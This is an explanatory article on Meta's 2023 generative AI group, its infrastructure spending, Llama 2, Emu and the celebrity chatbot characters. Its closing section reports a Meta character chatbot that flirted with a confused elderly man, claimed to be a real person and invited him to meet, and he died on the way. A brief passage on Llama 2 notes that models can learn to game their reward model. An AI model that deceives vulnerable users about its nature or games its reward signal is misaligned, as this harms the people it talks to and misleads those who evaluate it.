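# Meta's 2023 generative AI reorganization and the Meta AI assistant

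## Why Meta created a generative AI product group in February 2023

On 27 February 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta Platforms, announced that the company was forming a product group for generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice president at Meta, was to lead it, and its first members came from teams across the company. Seven months later Meta launched an assistant called Meta AI and a set of chatbot characters. In 2025 a larger division absorbed the group.

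Meta created the group when it did in large part because other companies had started competing to build generative AI products. The other reason was that Meta's organization and computers in 2022 were suited to a different kind of AI.

### The company in 2022

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta (2023) reported that about 2.96 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in December 2022, and that advertising brought in $113.6 billion of its $116.6 billion in revenue that year. The company already used machine learning to rank the posts in each person's feed, pick out short videos (Reels) from accounts the person did not follow, and help decide which ads to show. But these models only estimate how likely someone is to watch, click or buy something that already exists, and do not generate new content.

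Zuckerberg's best-known ambition was the metaverse, his plan for shared digital worlds that people would enter through virtual and augmented reality. In October 2021 he renamed the company, then called Facebook, after it. On the fourth-quarter 2021 earnings call, he told investors that Meta did not expect to build the metaverse alone. Reality Labs, the division in charge of headsets and metaverse software, lost $13.7 billion in 2022. That year, Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time and the company laid off about 11,000 people.

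Meta had also run a research laboratory, FAIR (originally Facebook AI Research), since 2013. The computer scientist Yann LeCun helped establish it, and it published much of its work openly. In June 2022 Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, broke up the central AI organization to which FAIR belonged, because its centralized structure had made it hard to integrate AI deeply into the products, as Meta (2022) explained. Teams working on recommendations, user protection and ads moved into product engineering, while FAIR moved into the research arm of Reality Labs with its charter unchanged. Axios, in *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022), noted that Google and Microsoft shared the goal of spreading machine learning through the whole company. A leadership team under Joelle Pineau, one of FAIR's heads, would review progress across Meta, but the plan put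 no single product team in charge of a technology that might serve every app.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request, to the public on 30 November 2022. Such chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that developers train on very large amounts of text. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. To write, the finished model predicts one piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Training and running these models both take a great deal of computing power, and Meta was short of the right kind.

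### The computing gap

In April 2023, Reuters reported on Meta's shortage of capacity for advanced AI work, drawing on an internal memo and interviews with 12 people. Zuckerberg and his senior executives had spent five hours reviewing that capacity at the end of summer 2022. In the memo, dated 20 September, the new head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, wrote that "We have a significant gap in our tooling, workflows and processes". He said Meta would have to change both the physical design of its infrastructure and its software.

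Meta's trouble began with its choice of chips. Until 2022 it ran most of its AI work on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips used in data centers for decades. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit neural networks far better because they perform many calculations at once, but they cost more, and one supplier, Nvidia, held about 80 per cent of the market. Meta had also begun to use its own chip for inference, the step in which a trained model produces an answer. Two of Reuters' sources said that by 2021 this combination was proving slower and less efficient than GPUs, and that the in-house chip was less flexible in the models it could run. Executives canceled the chip's large-scale rollout, planned for 2022, and instead ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year. Only one source gave the size of the order, and Meta declined to comment on it. Google had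 been using its own specialized AI chips since 2015.

Meta's existing data centers were not suited to the new hardware. GPUs draw more power and give off more heat than CPUs, and they have to sit close together with fast connections because many of them work on one model at once. The data centers needed 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity, along with liquid cooling. Meta paused or cancelled planned construction at four sites and recorded a $1.34 billion charge for data center assets in the last quarter of 2022. More than a dozen executives left during the upheaval, and AI infrastructure ended up with almost entirely new leadership. Meta also started planning a more ambitious chip, targeted for about 2025, that could train models as well as run them.

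Reuters put the added capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets such as buildings and servers, at about $4 billion a quarter. Meta's figures roughly match that estimate. By the company's own measure, capital expenditure rose from about $19.2 billion in 2021 to $32.0 billion in 2022, an average increase of $3.2 billion per quarter, and the increase had grown to $3.7 billion by the fourth quarter.

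Little of this was for generative AI. Four of Reuters' sources said the shortage had slowed Meta's response to two threats to its existing business: the rise of the video app TikTok, and Apple's privacy changes, which cut the data available for targeting ads. Meta needed better recommendation models to counter both, and these models required more computing power than CPUs could provide. In February 2023, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that "basically all of our AI capacity is going towards ads, feeds and Reels". On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Follow Up Call* (2023), she also described the AI build-out as mainly for the existing apps.

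Zuckerberg's account is more flattering, though it does not contradict the reporting on the main point. In Meta's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) from April, he said that a couple of years earlier he had asked for enough capacity to support existing products plus a buffer for major new ones, and that Meta was "no longer behind" on AI infrastructure. On the call about fourth-quarter 2023 results, he added that Meta had at first built too few GPU clusters for Reels, and that he then decided to build enough for Reels and a second AI service of the same size, whatever that turned out to be. The machines Meta bought to catch up with TikTok therefore also gave it room for chatbots. It is hard to establish from his later remarks whether he foresaw that use in 2021 or 2022.

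### When generative products became a priority

Accounts differ on how far ChatGPT prompted the change. Four people told Reuters, in the investigation that the Cyprus Mail carried, that Meta did not prioritize generative products until after ChatGPT appeared. They said FAIR had been publishing prototypes since late 2021, but the company was not focused on turning them into products. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesperson, replied that several teams had been building generative AI products for more than a year, and confirmed that the work had sped up in the months since ChatGPT's arrival.

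Both can be true, since a company can have people working on something without giving it much computing power or a senior manager. Li's remark about capacity supports the sources' account of how little priority the work had. Carvill was right that work was under way, judging by Zuckerberg's comments on Meta's results call of 1 February. Zuckerberg described generative "work streams" across almost every product, covering language models and models for images, video and avatars. He named generative AI as the main new product area for 2023, alongside a company-wide drive for efficiency, and said he wanted Meta to become a leader in it. He was also cautious about cost. A single generated image or chat exchange cost between a fraction of a cent and a few cents, which is a lot for a company that gives its services away to billions of people.

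Among Meta's rivals, Google had by then announced an experimental chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft had added AI to its Bing search engine, as Fox Business noted in *Zuckerberg says new Meta team to work on 'AI personas,' other features*.

### The announcement

On 27 February, Zuckerberg announced on Facebook and Instagram that Meta was creating a "top-level product group" for generative AI to "turbocharge our work in this area". Meta would start by "pulling together a lot of the teams" already working on the technology, as quoted by The Sun Daily. In the short term, the group would build "creative and expressive tools". Over the longer term, it would develop "AI personas that can help people in a variety of ways".

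He named some of the experiments: text chat in WhatsApp and Messenger, image filters for Instagram, new ad formats, and video and "multi-modal" experiences, which combine several kinds of media. The post set out a general direction, with few firm commitments and no dates. He warned that a lot of foundational work had to come before the "really futuristic experiences".

The group was small for a company that had about 86,000 employees at the end of 2022. *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars* (Barinka, 2023) reported that it would include dozens of employees from teams previously scattered through the company. On the same day, Snap, a smaller social media rival, announced a chatbot for its paying subscribers that ran on OpenAI's technology. Using another company's model let Snap release a product quickly, while Meta planned to build its own model.

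Al-Dahle, the group's head, spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in April 2020, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*. He would report directly to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, which Barinka read as a sign that Meta intended to put the technology into its whole range of products.

### A product group beside a research laboratory

Research laboratories and product groups do different work, even when their staff have similar training. FAIR's charter, as Bosworth had restated it in 2022, was to pursue fundamental breakthroughs through open science and broad collaboration. Its researchers chose problems partly for their scientific interest, and their work on a problem could end with a paper or a released model. A product group has to produce something that people use inside an app. Its model has to answer quickly, at an acceptable cost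 per reply and in a form that suits a messaging screen, and the company has to prevent it from producing output that the company would regret. On the February results call, Zuckerberg said he expected to treat generative AI as Meta usually treats new consumer products, by getting a product to hundreds of millions of users first and working on revenue afterwards.

The new group took over part of the work of turning Meta's research into products. According to Axios, its aim was to bring the language and image models that Meta's researchers had already built to Instagram, Facebook and the metaverse products more quickly. Longer-term research, including academic work that Meta would continue to publish, stayed outside the group.

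The arrangement also reversed part of the 2022 reorganization. Bosworth had spread AI teams among the products to bring them closer to the people building features. Nine months later Zuckerberg regrouped the generative teams, this time under the product chief. The two decisions are compatible because the Reels team can manage a model that only ranks Reels, whereas one language model could serve WhatsApp, Instagram and the ad business. Building a separate version for each would have wasted GPUs that Meta could not spare.

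### LLaMA and the group's first task

On Friday 24 February, three days before the announcement, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models built by FAIR in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. FAIR kept the models relatively small and trained them for longer. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) says the two largest learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times larger, and that the largest version was competitive with the best models from Google and its sister company DeepMind. FAIR used only publicly available training data. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which mattered as much as the scores to a company worried about the price of each reply.

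Meta released LLaMA under a license that allowed only non-commercial research. Axios called the license open source, but that term usually means that anyone may use, change and share the software for any purpose, including a commercial one. Academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories had to apply for the weights, the trained parameters the model needs to run, and Meta decided case by case. Within a week, someone had leaked the weights on the message board 4chan, according to the Neon Vagabond wiki.

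LLaMA was not yet part of any Meta product, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg, whose report Fortune (2023) carried. The released model continued whatever text a user gave it, which fell short of a dependable assistant. The researchers had tried fine-tuning it, or training it further on a narrower set of examples, to follow instructions. They found the results promising and left further work for later.

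Two people familiar with Al-Dahle's group told Reuters that it was at an early stage and was concentrating on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers train once, at great expense, and then adapt to many products. FAIR had built the first LLaMA, but the new product organization built its successor and every later Llama model, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Prakash (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg has spent billions on A.I* that Bosworth had told Nikkei Asia Meta hoped to put generative AI to commercial use by December. That target left the group less than a year to produce both the model and a use for it.

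## How far money and people moved from the metaverse to AI, 2023 to 2026

Meta's senior executives shifted their attention from the metaverse to AI in the spring of 2023, but the company did not move its money in the same way. Reality Labs lost more in 2023 than in 2022, and its losses kept growing through 2025, contrary to the common account that Zuckerberg gave up on the metaverse in 2023. Meta made substantial cuts to its virtual reality work in January 2026, almost three years after it created the GenAI group. By then it was spending so much on AI infrastructure that savings from the metaverse could pay for only a small fraction of it.

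### What executives said in spring 2023

On 14 March 2023, two weeks after announcing the GenAI group, Zuckerberg told staff in a letter that Meta would lay off another 10,000 people. He had promised investors a "year of efficiency", and most of the letter dealt with cutting costs and simplifying projects. He also called AI Meta's "single largest investment", as CNN reported, and wrote that building the metaverse "remains central to defining the future of social connection".

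Six weeks later, on the first-quarter earnings call, Zuckerberg said the story that Meta was moving away from the metaverse was "not accurate" (Robison, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg denied the ‘narrative’ that he’s ditching the metaverse*). He said Meta had worked on both AI and the metaverse for years and would continue to.

The two statements are compatible. In March Zuckerberg ranked Meta's investments by size, and in April he denied that the company had dropped one of them. He also meant more than chatbots by "AI" in the March letter. He mentioned helping people discover new content, which recommendation models do, and weeks earlier Susan Li had said that ads, feeds and Reels used practically all of Meta's AI capacity. Much of the "single largest investment" therefore went into the existing business.

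Investors gave Zuckerberg a reason to talk up AI and cost-cutting. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital held Meta shares, publicly urged him to reduce staff costs and metaverse spending. Morningstar analyst Ali Mogharabi thought the focus on AI was sensible but also "what the shareholders and the market want to hear". Angelo Zino of CFRA Research saw the layoffs as a switch from growing the metaverse "at any cost" to efficiency, with AI secondary.

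In April, Zuckerberg offered thin evidence that the metaverse was doing well. He said that half of the people who used Meta's Quest virtual reality headset on a given day spent more than an hour in it. This measures how long committed users stay, but not how many of them there are.

Andrew Bosworth gave better evidence of a change when he told Nikkei Asia in early April that he, Zuckerberg and Chris Cox were spending "most" of their time on the new AI team, according to Pringle (2023), in *Three of Meta’s top execs—including Mark Zuckerberg—are now spending most*. Bosworth also ran Reality Labs, so by his account the executive in charge of the metaverse was spending most of his time on AI. This was his own rough estimate, from an interview in which he also promoted Meta's AI as "at the very forefront".

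Both men presented generative AI as useful to the metaverse. Bosworth expected that people without programming skills would one day describe a virtual world and have a language model build it. Zuckerberg said AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, could appear as the avatars Meta had spent years developing.

### Staff

Barinka put the GenAI group's initial membership in the dozens. Even a hundred people would have been about 0.1 per cent of Meta's workforce at the end of 2022, while the layoffs announced in March removed 10,000.

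It is unclear how many of the new group's first members came from Reality Labs. Zuckerberg said only that they came from teams across the company. A count would also be hard to interpret, because FAIR had moved into the research arm of Reality Labs in June 2022. A language researcher who moved from FAIR to the new group would have counted as leaving the metaverse division, even if they had never worked on a headset.

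Meta spent most of its new AI money on buying or renting machines, and its total workforce shrank. Meta (2026) reported 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, over 7,000 fewer than three years earlier, even after six months of recruiting for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Annual revenue rose from $116.6 billion to $201.0 billion over the same period.

### Computing power

Computing power is the resource least likely to have moved from the metaverse to AI. If ads, feeds and Reels were using nearly all of Meta's AI capacity in early 2023, Reality Labs had little computing power to give up. The GenAI group could get GPUs only from new purchases or from the recommendation teams. The 2022 hardware overhaul mattered more to the group's prospects than anything Meta did with headsets.

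Meta does not publish a breakdown of its computing power by use, so outsiders can't tell how much now goes to generative products, but it is clearly far more than in 2023. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg described Muse, the personal agent app launched that September, as "very compute-intensive to run" and said he expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta had released Muse only in the United States and Canada partly because it needs so much computing power, according to IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026), a Chinese news report on the call.

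Ads and recommendations still compete with generative AI for the same machines. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had not yet found the limit of how much computing power its core business could usefully use. He was also testing how well Meta's newest large model, Muse Wonder, could improve the ad and recommendation systems on its own. This work belongs to both generative AI and the core business, so any split between them would be partly arbitrary.

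### Money

The table compares Reality Labs' operating loss with Meta's total capital expenditure. The figures for 2021 to 2025 come from Meta's annual results. Capital expenditure includes principal payments on finance leases, which are long-term rentals that work much like purchases on credit. The 2026 row shows forecasts Meta made in October 2026.

| Year | Reality Labs operating loss | Change on previous year | Meta's capital expenditure | Change on previous year |
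| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $10.2 billion | – | $19.2 billion | – |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion | +35% | $32.0 billion | +67% |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion | +18% | $28.1 billion | −12% |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | +10% | $39.2 billion | +40% |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | +8% | $72.2 billion | +84% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $18–19 billion | −6% to −1% | $135–145 billion | +87% to +101% |

*Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨亮, 2026), a Chinese summary of the third-quarter results, gave both 2026 forecasts and said Meta expected the Reality Labs loss to narrow to about $15 billion in 2027. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported the same range for capital expenditure.

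The 2023 row is hard to reconcile with the claim that Meta abandoned the metaverse that year. Reality Labs lost $2.4 billion more than in 2022, while Meta's total capital expenditure fell. For every dollar Reality Labs lost, Meta's capital expenditure was $2.34 in 2022 and $1.74 in 2023. The ratio passed its 2022 level only in 2025, when it reached $3.76, and it is about $7.60 at the midpoints of the 2026 forecasts. Total capital expenditure is an imprecise measure of AI spending, since Meta could buy fewer ordinary servers and more GPUs in the same year, but the loss at Reality Labs clearly grew in 2023.

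Meta did restrain Reality Labs after 2022, which supports a weaker version of the claim. The division's losses grew more slowly every year. Had they kept rising at the 2022 pace, it would have lost about $33 billion in 2025 instead of $19.2 billion. But the investor pressure of 2022 explains this restraint at least as well as a preference for AI does, and the division still had a very large budget. Reality Labs lost $53 billion between 2023 and 2025, and by the middle of 2026 its total losses were approaching $88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026).

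Meta's spending on AI infrastructure outgrew its plans. In January 2026 the company expected capital expenditure of $115 to $135 billion for the year. By October it had raised the midpoint of that forecast by $15 billion, about four-fifths of what Reality Labs was on course to lose in 2026.

The two columns measure different things, however. An operating loss is a year's costs minus that year's revenue, and a Reality Labs engineer's salary counts in full in the year Meta pays it. Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets, and accountants spread it over the assets' working life as depreciation. If Meta buys $5 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, its costs rise by about $1 billion a year. In 2025 Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion, but its depreciation and amortization was $18.6 billion.

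Capital expenditure is also a poor measure of Meta's spending on generative AI. It includes servers used to rank Reels and choose ads, but leaves out AI researchers' pay and the computing power Meta rents from other companies. Meta named both omitted items among the main reasons its expenses would grow in 2026.

Reality Labs, Meta's metaverse division, had costs (its revenue plus its loss) of $19.9 billion in 2024 and $21.4 billion in 2025. That was 21 per cent of Meta's total costs in 2024 and 18 per cent in 2025. For 2026, 杨亮 reported a forecast of $175 to $179 billion in total expenses. If Reality Labs brings in about as much revenue as in 2025, its share will be around 12 per cent. The division's share has fallen since 2024 mainly because the rest of Meta's costs grew so fast.

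Advertising paid for most of that growth. Meta's apps made an operating profit of $102.5 billion in 2025, and the company borrowed another $29.9 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, still fell from $52.1 billion in 2024 to $43.6 billion in 2025. Gerut reported that it was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### The cuts of 2026 and the turn to glasses

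In January 2026 Meta laid off about 10 per cent of Reality Labs' staff, estimated at more than 1,000 people, and closed three virtual reality studios. GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division* attributed the layoffs to a shift of resources towards AI.

Zuckerberg said on the results call later that month that most of the division's investment would now go to glasses and other wearable devices. Horizon, Meta's social virtual world, would focus on mobile phones, and virtual reality would have to become profitable over the coming years. He expected the division to lose about as much in 2026 as in 2025, and said losses would probably peak that year.

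Sales of Meta's smart glasses more than tripled in 2025, yet Reality Labs' revenue rose by only 3 per cent that year and fell by 12 per cent in the fourth quarter. Falling headset sales probably account for much of the difference. In the third quarter of 2026, the division's revenue dropped 6 per cent to $443 million because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Zuckerberg said then that Meta would release new virtual reality devices only when it had "major breakthroughs".

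Zuckerberg has not abandoned virtual reality. Meta plans to launch virtual reality glasses at $1,299.99 in spring 2027, though it has not announced a new Quest. According to IT之家, Zuckerberg said on the October call that he still believed everyday glasses that blend the digital and physical worlds would have to start from virtual reality.

The smart glasses make it difficult to separate Meta's metaverse work from its AI work. They include Meta's assistant, and in October 2026 Zuckerberg described personal superintelligence, his term for a highly capable AI agent for every person, as "now also the focus of Reality Labs". Muse was due on the glasses the following month. Meta reports a single loss for Reality Labs, so spending on virtual worlds could have started falling well before 2026 without changing the total, if spending on glasses rose to replace it.

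In October 2026, Meta said it would move investment out of Reality Labs to help fund its AI work, according to Gerut. If the division's loss falls to about $15 billion in 2027 as planned, Meta will save $3 to $4 billion, or between 2 and 3 per cent of its expected capital expenditure for 2026.

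## The assistant and the celebrity characters launched in September 2023

The GenAI group released its first major consumer products on 27 September 2023, well before the December target Bosworth had mentioned. At Connect, Meta's annual developer conference, Zuckerberg introduced the Meta AI assistant and 28 AI characters, many with the faces of celebrities. Both started as test versions for users in the United States, in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta kept the assistant but withdrew the celebrity characters after about ten months. A variant of one of them stayed online and drew Meta into a dispute in 2025 over what its chatbots could say to vulnerable people.

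### How the assistant handled a request

Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* gives the example of friends in a group chat choosing a hiking trail near Santa Cruz. One of them types "@MetaAI" and a question. Classifiers, programs trained to recognize prohibited content, check the message. If it looks likely to lead to a harmful reply, the system sends a pre-written one instead. Otherwise, a custom language model derived from Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, writes an answer. Microsoft's Bing search engine supplies current facts, because a language model's training data doesn't include text published after its training. Classifiers also check the answer before everyone in the chat sees it.

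After the hike, someone types "@MetaAI /imagine" and describes a badge with a hiker and redwood trees. Emu, Meta's image model, produces a picture from the description within seconds. Meta put a visible watermark on these pictures and, according to its *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, altered some prompts before they reached the model. An image model asked for a nurse might draw only women, so Meta's software could add "male" or "female" to the prompt in rotation.

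Only the assistant and two sports characters had access to search. The other characters had little information about anything after 2022.

### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, this time for commercial use as well as research. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave their affiliation in *Llama 2* as "GenAI, Meta". They first trained the model on 2 trillion tokens of text (pretraining), then turned it into a chat model (fine-tuning), starting with 27,540 prompts and answers written mostly for this purpose. They had set aside millions of examples from other datasets because fewer, higher-quality examples gave better results.

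The second part of fine-tuning was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences as a training signal. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from the model and chose the better one. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons and used them to train reward models, which are networks that read a prompt and an answer and give the answer a score. Training a reward model means adjusting it to reduce this quantity:

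loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b) − m)

Here r is the score, x is the prompt, a is the answer the annotator preferred and b is the one they rejected. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. The margin m is larger when the annotator judged the preferred answer to be much better, so the model has to learn a wider gap between the two scores.

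Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals can conflict, as when someone asks for detailed instructions for making a bomb. They used the safety score when a prompt was tagged as risky or an answer's safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's own test data, 89 per cent of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of all unsafe answers. Meta used the same two-model approach for the products it launched at Connect.

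The chat model went through five rounds of this training. In the earlier rounds, it generated several answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it further on the highest-scoring ones. They later added a second method, which adjusts the model directly to raise its score but subtracts a penalty if it drifts too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, a model can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

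Human raters compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. They preferred the Llama model 36 per cent of the time and called a tie 31.5 per cent of the time, so the two were about equal on ordinary conversation. The prompts included no coding or reasoning problems, and Llama 2 was well behind OpenAI's models on coding benchmarks. That gap mattered less for an assistant meant for tasks such as helping friends choose a trail.

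The characters also required a model that could stay in role. Early versions of the chat model tended to forget an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. Touvron and colleagues addressed this with a method called Ghost Attention. They attached the instruction to every user message in a set of sample conversations so that the model would generate replies that stayed in role. Then they deleted the instruction from every message except the first and trained the model on the result. The model learned to follow an instruction that appeared only once for more than 20 turns, until the conversation exceeded the amount of text it could process at a time. It is unclear whether Meta used this exact method for the celebrity characters.

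Touvron and colleagues trained the published Llama 2 without data from Meta's users, but Meta used public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos and videos, to train the models behind the new features. It excluded private posts and private messages between friends, though it reserved the right to use people's conversations with the AIs.

### Emu

Emu is a latent diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the text emerges. A latent one does this on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computing. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), who also belonged to the GenAI group, thanked Al-Dahle for his support. They first trained the model on 1.1 billion pairs of images and text. It could then draw a wide range of things, but the pictures were often unattractive.

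They fixed this by fine-tuning it on just 2,000 high-quality pictures. Automatic filters cut a pool of billions of images to 200,000, partly using signals such as the number of likes. Trained annotators then cut it to 20,000, and specialists who knew photography chose the final 2,000 for qualities such as composition and lighting. The researchers also stopped the training early, because training too long on so few pictures narrows the range of images a model can produce.

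Five people judged each pair of pictures without seeing the prompt. On a standard set of 1,600 prompts, they found the fine-tuned model's picture more attractive 82.9 per cent of the time and the original model's 15.4 per cent of the time. Emu won 68.4 per cent of comparisons with SDXL, a leading publicly available model, on the same set, and 71.3 per cent on a set based on what real users ask for. Fine-tuning on just 100 pictures raised the win rate against SDXL from about 25 to 60 per cent.

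Most of the improvement therefore came from a small amount of careful human selection, as with the written examples for Llama 2. The results measure how attractive Meta's raters found the pictures. Fine-tuning did not fix every weakness, and Meta warned users that a request for a pen and a pencil might produce two pens.

### The 28 characters

Each character had a name, a personality and a profile on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's launch post listed 14 performers who would play characters, with at least three more to follow. Kendall Jenner was Billie, a supportive older sister. Tom Brady was Bru, who argued about sports, and Snoop Dogg was the Dungeon Master, who ran text adventure games. The performers lent only their likenesses, and the characters were supposed to be different people. Users typed messages and received text replies while the performer's animated face rolled its eyes or laughed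 (Oreskovic, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just launched Meta’s plan to catch up on AI*). Zuckerberg said spoken replies would come within a year.

Zuckerberg said Meta built a cast of characters partly for entertainment and partly because people would want different AIs for different purposes. He told the conference that he did not expect "one singular superintelligence that everyone interacts with", as quoted in Tech Brew's *Meet the Meta AI cinematic universe*. Meta added that talking to the characters should feel like talking to familiar people, which explains why it used celebrities. Axios' *Meta debuts new AI assistant and chatbots* also pointed to a commercial motive, since people who chat inside Meta's apps spend more time there, and Meta can make money from that time.

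He also presented AI as one of three pillars of the metaverse, along with mixed reality and smart glasses, but Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester noticed that speakers at the event had barely used the word "metaverse".

The Information reported that Meta was paying one top creator up to $5 million over two years for six hours in a studio, according to Business Insider's *Meta is paying the celebrity faces behind its AI chatbots* (2023). The Decoder's *Meta pays top dollar for celebrity AI twins* adds, from the same report, that other deals were similarly priced and that the contract was non-exclusive. Meta did not publish the fees, so these figures come only from The Information's sources. Even if all 14 performers had received $5 million, the total of $70 million would have been about 0.25% of Meta's 2023 capital expenditure.

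Within a week of the launch, characters were disparaging products and sponsors that their performers promoted in real life, as Sternlicht (2023) reported in *Meta’s AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D’Amelio and Tom Brady*. This was a risk of giving a celebrity's face to a character whose replies were unscripted.

A child could also mistake a character for the celebrity under another name. In one case reported by Fortune (2023), child psychiatrist Elizabeth Adams asked her nine-year-old daughter why Kendall Jenner's character was called Billie, and the girl guessed that Jenner was hiding her identity because she was famous.

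### Withdrawal and AI Studio

Meta took down the celebrity accounts in the summer of 2024. The Information, which broke the news, reported that the characters had failed to interest users. *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots* (Siegler, 2024) quotes a passage saying that none had a particularly large following, especially compared with the performer's own account. Meta had bought the right to use the likenesses for two years, and it never released the second group of characters. Siegler had predicted that the novelty would fade because users knew they were not talking to the real celebrity.

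Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who said Meta had learned from the characters how people could use AIs "to connect and create in unique ways" and called AI Studio "an evolution" of the idea. The published evidence that the characters failed is mostly follower counts, which do not measure how often people chatted. But the early withdrawal supports The Information's account, since companies seldom end a popular product more than a year before its contracts expire.

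Meta had built its own characters on a platform called AI Studio. At the 2023 launch, it said it would eventually open the platform to outsiders, and in the summer of 2024 it made doing so the center of its plans for characters. Users could now invent a character, and creators could make an AI version of themselves. Meta no longer had to guess which personalities people would like or pay someone for each face. But it had far more characters to supervise. By 2025 there were thousands, most of them made by users from a Meta template.

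Meta still had some interest in celebrities. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the company was negotiating with actors for the right to use their voices in its AI products. Talks had repeatedly stalled because the actors' representatives wanted stricter limits on how the voices could be used.

Some of the characters without celebrity faces remained until January 2025. A Meta executive, Connor Hayes, had told the Financial Times that AI profiles would one day exist on Meta's platforms much as ordinary accounts do. People looked for such profiles and found the old characters. Those profiles had not posted since April 2024, and users had almost universally ignored them, according to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*. Meta deleted them and said the public had confused them with Hayes's plans.

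### Safeguards and the Responsible AI team

At launch, Meta promised protections besides the classifiers and the safety reward model. Testers had spent thousands of hours on red teaming, trying to provoke harmful replies so that developers could fix the causes. Meta said in *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) that training on safety guidelines would make the AIs less likely to give replies unsuitable for any age group, and that the AIs would suggest support organizations when asked certain questions about suicide or eating disorders. Notices would tell people they were talking to an AI. Parents using Meta's supervision tools would learn when their teenager first used the AIs in Messenger and could see which ones the teenager chatted with.

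On launch day, Senator Edward Markey asked Meta to keep minors off the chatbots. Meta declined, and in its reply that October it also defended training its models on teenagers' conversations. It said using data from teens as well as adults was "imperative", as quoted in a later letter by Markey (2025).

In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Meta had formed the team in 2019 to look for problems in its AI systems, such as training data that lacked diversity, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. Verdict reported that most members moved to the GenAI group and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the team's members would still support such work across Meta, according to International Business Times' *Meta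 Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team To Focus More On*.

The move is well documented, but its effect on safety is harder to judge. Specialists inside a product group can influence a design early, before it becomes hard to change. But they also work for the managers who have to ship the product, so it is harder for them to object. Whether Meta's safety work became weaker depends on how much authority these specialists kept, which the announcement did not make clear.

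### "Big sis Billie" and the rules on minors

When Meta removed Kendall Jenner's character, it kept a variant called "Big sis Billie" in Messenger. The variant used a picture of a different woman but opened conversations with the same words. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and was increasingly confused, began exchanging messages with it. His family gave the transcript to Reuters, and *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes its contents.

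The chatbot's messages to Wongbandue became flirtatious, though he had never asked for romantic role play. It proposed a meeting and gave him an address in New York. When he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot replied that she was. He set out one evening to catch a train, fell near a parking lot and died three days later.

Meta had promised notices in 2023, and this conversation began with a warning that AI had generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the character's name, while beside her picture was the blue check mark that Meta uses for authentic profiles. The chatbot's own replies contradicted the AI label. It is unclear from the transcript whether Wongbandue would have stayed at home if the replies had not contradicted it, though his daughter believes that he probably would have.

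Meta declined to comment on the death or on why it let chatbots claim to be real. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie and other Meta characters were still flirting with users and suggesting meetings.

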